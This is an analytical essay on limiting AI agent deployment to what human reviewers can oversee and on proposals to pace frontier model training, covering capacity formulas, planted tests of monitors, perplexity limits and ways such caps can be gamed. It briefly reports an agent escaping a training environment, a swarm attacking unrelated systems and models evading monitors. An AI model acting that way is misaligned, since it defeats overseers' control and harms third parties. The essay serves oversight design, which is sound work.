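Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set thresholds for reviewer capacity and slow or pause their agents when those thresholds are exceeded. This is easiest where one organisation governs every agent, because it can slow them all. They contrast this case with shared platforms and the open internet, where much of the load may come from other people's agents. An overloaded company can't pause those agents, so it has to rely on the platform's rules or limit what it accepts.

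Naito's basic rule for limiting what an institution accepts is that the number of submissions multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the reviewer time available. The capacity formula applies the same rule to agents. In the first example, 160 escalated actions at 6 minutes each take 960 minutes, which is 80% of the 1,200 minutes that 20 reviewers have in an hour.

An institution that can't accept everything must choose what to review first. If AI judges the quality of submissions, its mistakes affect the choice, and if people judge it, they use up the time the limit was meant to save. Naito would avoid both problems by counting features such as pages, claims and references, and limiting the total load on reviewers. Anyone above the limit could still submit by accepting a wait, which would be tied to their identity so they couldn't avoid it by opening a new account. Naito acknowledges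 that such waits raise ethical problems, including unequal burdens and late access for people with a good case.

Naito's simulation estimates that this design would delay overload by a median of three years compared with only adding or improving reviewers. That figure depends on assumed growth rates, and in most runs the advantage disappears if the effect fades within about six years. Naito presents the design as a way to give institutions time to adapt.

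Naito's earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), proposes daily caps on cases, a ban on approving cases in batches, approval screens that deliberately slow reviewers down, and limits on how quickly organisations adopt AI. It argues that people who read a great deal of AI output come to treat its style as normal and notice fewer errors, so their real capacity falls even while they are paying attention. The paper cites evidence for parts of this process but no long-term study of the whole. It also predicts that organisations will use autonomous AI less in high-stakes fields as the technology becomes more capable. The growth of Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve, suggests that heavier reliance on AI is at least as likely.

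The business scholar Tom Davenport argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents, because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. As an example of how large swarms have become, he cites the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on a mathematical problem.

The capacity formula can produce a number close to Davenport's. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour, so 11 such agents would almost reach the limit of 8,000. But the same reviewers could oversee 111 agents with the better monitor. A ban based on the number of agents would also treat 10,000 agents that can only write proofs more strictly than one agent with access to a bank's payment system. Developers could avoid the ban by giving the same work to fewer, faster agents.

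### Proposals to pace AI development

In autumn 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing the development of more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI was helping to build its successors, and this had made progress much faster since about the summer. A swarm of agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

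Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without stopping training altogether. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, to confirm that its models are safe. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more informative, so he believes one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

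In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without human involvement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is long enough for many automated tests, but METR needed eleven weeks to study a single question about Anthropic's rate of progress.

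OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measures, according to an extract in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

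Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm, also called loss, is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*i*)

where *N* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and *p*(*i*) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. Pachocki expects major new capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data.

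OpenAI's models may pass through that range quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in under seven weeks instead of 11 months. If reaching the monitoring milestone took longer than seven weeks, the limit would have an effect.

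Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported the idea on 30 November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, because no company can comply with a threshold that hasn't been set.

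Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with the company's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

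In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight models, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones did overall. If this also held at the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold there, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into the later stages of training.

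Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Davidmanheim argues that, for this reason, Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Evaluators could avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in a shared test text.

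### How the two kinds of limit differ

An organisation could still run more copies of an existing agent if the capability of new models were limited, so that limit would not protect an overloaded review team. Limiting one organisation's deployment would not stop a developer from training a model that its monitors cannot understand.

But more capable models can reduce the number of actions that reviewers can safely oversee. If a new model evaded the original monitor more often, raising its miss rate from 10% to 50%, the limit set by misses would fall from 8,000 to 1,600 actions an hour, even if the reviewers worked as well as before. An organisation should therefore repeat its planted tests whenever it changes the model behind its agents. Under Pachocki's milestone, which is based on similar reasoning, developers across the industry would have to improve their monitoring before they trained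 more capable models.

The consequences of setting a limit badly also differ. An organisation that sets its own cap too low loses some output and can raise the cap the next day. A limit on new models can delay medical research around the world, and one set too high could allow a company to build a system that nobody can control. Limits on new models therefore warrant more evidence and outside scrutiny, but this is no reason to postpone caps on single deployments until countries agree.

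### Does delay do more harm than it prevents?

Holding back useful work can do harm. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites scientific discovery and treatments for disease as reasons to keep building smarter AI. In network security, attackers can act before defenders finish their reviews.

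For a single deployment, an organisation can weigh delay against harm. Suppose reviewing an action costs $10 in staff time and delay, and reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they see. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, review pays for itself only if each harmful action would cause more than $200,000 of damage. If one in 100 is harmful, the threshold falls to $2,000. Delay is therefore a strong objection to reviewing routine, reversible actions, but a much weaker one where a mistake could kill someone or expose private records.

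### Will rivals wait?

A company that slows down alone can lose customers to competitors that don't. OpenAI says that after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It argues for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

A law can solve this problem among companies in one country, as the limit on cervical smears does among American laboratories. International competition is harder to manage, and it matters more for new models than for most deployments. A French hospital that limits how many AI-drafted treatment plans a doctor approves each day does not lose patients to a Chinese hospital, but an AI developer competes directly with foreign companies. Amodei thinks a complete pause is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI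 first. He also warns that some kinds of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and will need government support.

The companies that propose the rules would also benefit from shaping them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to industry self-regulation and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race while preparing to go public. A limit that kept companies in their current positions could benefit Anthropic. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it does not make pacing a bad idea. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom.

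### What if reviewers catch very little?

The capacity formula counts reviews whether or not they work. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people let most of the dangerous commands through. Under the formula, an organisation that hired more reviewers who performed that badly could run more agents, even though the extra reviewers prevented little harm.

The limit based on misses reduces this problem, because planted tests measure what the monitor and reviewers stop together. An organisation should also test them separately. If adding the reviewers barely changes the result, the organisation should give them more time, better information or fewer cases. If none of that helps, it could rely on automatic checks for those actions and move the reviewers to work where they catch more. Where no check works well enough, the organisation has no safe basis for letting agents act.

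### Can companies game a cap?

Managers can raise the limit by changing any number in the capacity formula. If they cut the official review time from 6 minutes to 3, the limit doubles. They can count supervisors who rarely review anything as full-time reviewers. They can also have an agent put ten commands in one script so that they count as one action. A ban on approving actions in batches would not stop this unless it defined "action" carefully.

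Planted tests would expose hurried reviews and monitors that miss harmful actions, if they included long scripts with one harmful command hidden in them. They would be less effective against false records of staff hours, which inspectors would have to check. The evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could run the tests and check the records there, but most organisations that use agents will never have such evaluators.

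Limits on new models have the same weakness. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to a letter that regularly occurs. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but a company could use subtler ones or change what it trains the model to predict, and it might be unclear whether that counted as cheating.

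They also warn of an overhang, meaning progress that companies discover but cannot yet use. If someone leaks that progress, or a company breaks the limit, capabilities could rise very quickly. They still favour a perplexity limit, because the time gained may outweigh the harm from later acceleration, and a flawed standard can be improved. Limits on deployment can create an overhang too. An organisation that lifts its cap all at once could multiply its agents within hours, so it should raise the cap in steps and test again after each one.

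### Can AI enlarge oversight capacity?

If an AI tool's summaries cut the review time per case from 6 minutes to 3, the capacity limit doubles. This is a gain as long as the miss rate doesn't rise. Naito replies that such a tool helps only once, whereas the load can keep growing. But Naito's model also allows capacity to grow by a constant percentage each year, and reviewers then never fall behind if their capacity grows at least as fast as the load. The number of human reviewers is unlikely to grow that quickly for long, but the capacity of AI monitors might, because an organisation can buy more computing power.

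People would still have to test the monitors, and the required testing grows with volume. An organisation that takes ten times as many actions and wants to miss no more harmful ones in total must cut its miss rate to a tenth. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 0.1%, it needs the monitor to catch all of about 3,000 planted harmful actions, compared with about 300 for 1%. This is still far less work than reviewing 80,000 actions an hour, but someone has to devise 3,000 realistic and varied harmful actions. AI can help write them, although it may leave out the kinds that a similar monitor would miss.

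### Do organisations already limit themselves?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI affects society. If they are right, many organisations will adopt agents too slowly to overwhelm their reviewers, and a formal cap on deployment would make little difference to those organisations.

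This is plausible for a hospital that must retrain staff and rewrite procedures before it can use an agent. It is less reassuring where an organisation already uses agents and only has to run more of them, as Anthropic did. Slow adaptation doesn't protect institutions from outsiders who adapt quickly, as curl's maintainers found when accurate AI-written reports arrived faster than they could assess them. It can also delay the hiring, training and rules that oversight requires.

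A cap would be a small burden for a slow adopter. If its agents take 500 actions an hour and the limit is 8,000, it can carry on as before. The main burden would be the planted tests, so a regulator could exempt low-volume organisations unless their agents can do serious harm.

### A uniform cap and its alternatives

Suppose the organisation with 20 reviewers wants its agents to take 40,000 actions an hour, and 0.3% of these are irreversible or could do great harm. A uniform cap would allow 8,000 actions an hour. If the reviewers instead checked every dangerous action, they would review 120 an hour and have time for 40 others chosen at random. All 40,000 actions could then go ahead.

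| Approach | What happens to the 40,000 actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cap | 8,000 proceed and the others wait | It delays a great deal of harmless work |
| Cap on high-impact actions | People review 120, and the rest proceed with random checks | Someone may classify a dangerous action as harmless |
| Automatic limits | Software blocks any action beyond a fixed limit | Harmful actions can stay within the limits |
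| Liability | The organisation decides how much to review | It may never pay for the harm it causes |

The cap on high-impact actions makes much better use of reviewers, but only if the organisation classifies actions honestly. The random checks help catch misclassified actions. At 40 an hour, reviewers would see 320 low-risk actions in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of the actions labelled low-risk were dangerous, they would find about three a day. A regulator could also decide in advance that certain categories count as high-impact, such as large payments, deletions without a backup and changes to the monitors themselves.

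Automatic limits work well alongside human review because they apply at any speed. A spending limit or a block on outside connections can contain an agent that has fooled both its monitor and its reviewer. But as Knight Capital's price check showed, a numerical limit won't stop a harmful action whose numbers look ordinary. It also can't detect a series of small actions that together cause great damage, so the random checks should sometimes cover an agent's whole session.

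Liability would let the organisation choose its staffing but make it pay for any harm. This works well when victims notice the harm quickly and can trace it, but less well for hidden errors. *The Supervision Paradox* argues that when reviewers miss more mistakes, the penalties that should restrain an organisation rarely apply, and the harm builds up unseen. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what the organisation could pay. If a company worth $1 billion takes a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million.

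There is a strong case for limiting deployment to what people can review when the possible harms are irreversible or very large. For routine actions that people can undo, automatic limits, random checks and liability would usually be enough. In both cases, liability should fall on the organisation that sets the workload, because blaming a reviewer who has 20 seconds per case does not make the review safer.
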